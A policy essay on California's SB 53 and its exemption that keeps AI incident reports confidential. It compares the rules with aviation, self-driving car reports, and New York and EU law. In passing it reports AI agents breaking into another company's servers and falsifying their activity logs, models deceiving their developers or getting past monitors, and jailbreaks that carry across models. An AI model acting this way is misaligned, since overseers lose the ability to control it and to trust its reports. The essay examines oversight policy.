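By 8 July, Wiener's bill required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, summarizes that version without mentioning an exemption from the Public Records Act. It later lists the exemption among amendments that Wiener had accepted, so those amendments very probably added it to the bill.

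The same amendments added the annual report. The committee argued that otherwise only the Attorney General would see incident reports, and other decision-makers could miss serious risks. It therefore let the Attorney General share reports within government and required the annual report, a summary that it described as public. It justified the exemption only with the short finding about public safety that California's constitution requires.

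It isn't clear who asked for the exemption. The trade groups whose letters the committee quoted had many complaints about disclosure, but these were about the documents companies would have to publish. The bill's supporters praised the reporting system without discussing who would see the reports.

The bill then became narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes Wiener had made to answer the bill's opponents in a second analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September. Cal OES had also replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of incident reports.

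| Subject | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
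| A model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable under the committee's amendments | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summarized for Cal OES in confidence |

The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under the July wording. OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs, and their break-in to another company's servers almost certainly cost that company money. Wiener blames the veto of SB 1047 for the gap in the law, but an earlier draft of his own SB 53 would probably have covered the attack too.

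### Candor

The usual argument for confidentiality is that people report more when a report can't hurt them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides, for lessons that might apply to AI. It finds that legal uncertainty and fear of liability were among the most common reasons for not reporting. In one survey it cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if nobody could obtain the report for a lawsuit.

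That argument is weaker when reporting is mandatory. Frontier developers must report incidents, and large ones risk a penalty if they don't. The exemption also offers companies less than the physicians wanted, since people suing them can still demand the reports, and nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using the reports against them.

Still, a legal duty doesn't remove the problem, because the developer decides first whether an event meets the definition, and its report needs only a short statement of what happened. Wei and Heim describe how companies have used similar discretion. Carmakers under federal investigation denied that their vehicles had defects, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the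 encryption key. If AI companies expected publicity, they would have one more reason to read SB 53's definition narrowly.

The working group also doubted that requiring reports is enough. It cited evidence of low compliance with required reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggested combining reporting with safe harbors (promises not to penalize those who report) or other incentives. SB 53 has no safe harbor for incident reports. Adding one would probably encourage candor more than keeping the reports confidential would.

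### Security and trade secrets

The Legislature cited safety to justify the exemption, and industry groups made a similar argument about other documents. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing a company's cyber defenses to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. The comparison also applies to an incident report that explains how a model got past its monitors.

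The argument for confidentiality is strongest when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. Wei and Heim note that companies can often patch a security hole, but a safety problem within a model may be harder to correct. A detailed account of such a problem could remain useful to attackers for a long time.

The working group proposed controlling the timing of disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that companies can publish general details of a risk without harming security, but says those who could fix a specific vulnerability should be notified before any wider disclosure. The report's next sentence warns that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups left out that warning when they quoted the passage to the Legislature in September. They also used the passage to argue against the confidential summaries that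 companies would send to Cal OES, although it is about what to make public.

Confidentiality can make other companies less safe, too. The working group observed that models from different developers often share weaknesses, and that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on one model may work on many others. If a company reports such a flaw under SB 53, the state may never tell competitors whose models share it.

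On trade secrets, the working group thought companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if it stored the information securely. The trade groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might break into Cal OES's files, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements could make people less safe. That is an argument for collecting less information or protecting it better, but it has little bearing on whether Cal OES should release a harmless part of what it already holds.

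Redaction would protect most trade secrets. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the frameworks they publish, and the Legislature could have applied the same rule to incident reports. The few facts that the Cal OES form requires would rarely need heavy redaction. But the state might have to withhold almost the whole report in some national security cases, such as one in which a model helped someone make a dangerous pathogen.

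### Learning, reputation and oversight

The simplest argument for disclosure is that people outside the company can learn from its mistakes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how aviation databases, such as those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), give the whole industry a detailed public record of incidents to learn from. Volunteers have built similar databases for AI, but no comparable investigators support them. Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the information needed for safety work.

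Publishing SB 53 reports would help researchers a little by giving them a date and the company's own description of each event, including some events that never reach the news. But a developer writes its report within 15 days and doesn't have to explain the cause. The NTSB's records are useful because specialists have investigated the accidents, and publishing the Cal OES filings wouldn't provide that kind of investigation.

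A second argument concerns reputation. The working group believed that companies compete to improve safety when they disclose their safety measures and others verify them. But it was writing about safety practices and risk assessments, and disclosing incidents may have a different effect. A company with excellent monitoring could look worse than a careless competitor because it detects more incidents.

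Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Fear of being caught may have led companies to take more care. However, the finding concerns reports to a government office, so it supports mandatory reporting more directly than it supports publication.

The third argument is that confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking on the state itself. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them. Outsiders can't tell whether Cal OES does this, because they don't know how many reports it has received or what it did with them. Even Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee whose amendments appear to have introduced the exemption, said in August that she couldn't tell whether anyone was complying.

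Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the Legislature and the Governor may receive copies, and that the annual report will give the public some information. But Cal OES decides whether to send those copies, and the law doesn't require the annual report to describe what the state did about an incident. This argument for disclosure is the hardest to rebut, partly because Cal OES could satisfy it by publishing only the number of reports, the time it took to review them and the number it passed on, without revealing a vulnerability or naming a company.

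Some of the disagreement comes from wanting to use one system both to learn from past incidents and to hold companies responsible for them. SB 53 relies on a single filing for both. Wei and Heim distinguish the two purposes and found that systems rarely serve both, because learning requires trust and accountability requires penalties. They suggest that governments may need separate systems.

### What aviation does

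Supporters of confidential reporting often point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so that the people reporting don't have to trust their regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

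NASA's aviation safety reporting program differs from SB 53 in ways that weaken it as a precedent. Reporting to NASA is voluntary and comes mostly from individuals, such as pilots, who get protection from penalties in return. SB 53 compels companies to report and gives them no such protection. NASA also publishes many of the reports, without names, in a searchable database, whereas California withholds both the reporter's identity and the account. Copying NASA's practice would therefore mean publishing more than California does under SB 53, although with so few AI companies it would be harder to hide which one had reported.

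Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that companies will take part, either. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

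In aviation, confidential reporting is mainly for errors and close calls. Airlines must report serious accidents, and the NTSB investigates them and publishes its findings. The NTSB has no power to regulate, which according to Wei and Heim makes companies more willing to cooperate.

SB 53 does nearly the opposite, because three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the reports on those events are confidential. The only close calls it covers are those in which a model deceives its developer, although close calls are far more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. The comparison with NASA's system does favor confidentiality for reports of deception, but for incidents that have killed people, aviation is a better argument for publication than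 against it.

### Self-driving cars

California already publishes incident reports from one part of the AI industry. Companies that test self-driving cars must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which posts the reports online under each company's name. It has posted hundreds, so publicity has not stopped companies from filing.

But a collision on a public road is hard to hide, because another driver, a passenger or a police officer can often contradict the company. If a model deceives its developer inside a data center, there may be no outside witness, so a company that fears publicity has a better chance of concealing the incident.

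Public reports can also be misleading. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes crash data by company, and later admitted that the report was false. Video of the crash helped expose the omission. Whether or not a report is public, someone has to be able to check it against other evidence.

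### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). If New York's officials read the definition as California's do, they wouldn't hear about an attack like the one on Hugging Face either.

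New York's Freedom of Information Law already gives agencies general grounds for withholding parts of such reports that contain trade secrets or could endanger someone's life or safety if released. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to SB 53, according to Singer and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than SB 53. Sidhu and colleagues list serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the Act's definition, like most of SB 53's, requires that harm has happened. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" report serious incidents to the EU AI Office.

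EU law is stricter than California's about confidentiality in one respect. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the law, while SB 53's exemption probably only permits Cal OES to withhold a report. However, people in the EU can request documents from the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, and can argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests. California's exemption doesn't allow that argument.

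### The proposals of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, the main proposals in California were OpenAI's August request for a stronger SB 53, Newsom's executive order and the November recommendations. On incidents, both the order and the recommendations concerned widening what companies must report.

The executive order addressed a gap in SB 53's procedure for updates. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It doesn't require the same review of what counts as an incident, even though the working group had recommended reviewing that regularly.

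Singer and colleagues also focus on reporting to the government in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment. Their views may have some influence in the state government because one co-author, Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and another, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

A wider definition of "critical safety incident" would extend the exemption, which covers every report of such an incident. The public would gain mainly from a fuller annual report, since the change would not by itself make any individual report public.

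Repealing the exemption might not make the reports public. The Public Records Act separately protects records of complaints to Cal OES and of the agency's investigations, and Cal OES could argue that incident reports are one or the other. Lawmakers who wanted the reports published would need to require it explicitly.

The state could make incidents public without posting every report in full. Following the working group's approach to vulnerabilities, Cal OES could first warn the companies able to fix a flaw and publish an account later. The working group's proposal to share anonymized findings with other developers would help the industry sooner, though the public would still have to wait. There is a precedent for redaction in SB 1047, which would have given the public redacted versions of the records that companies had to produce, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer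 Protection. A delayed and redacted account would suit incidents that have already injured people, while reports of deception that has harmed nobody could stay confidential for longer.
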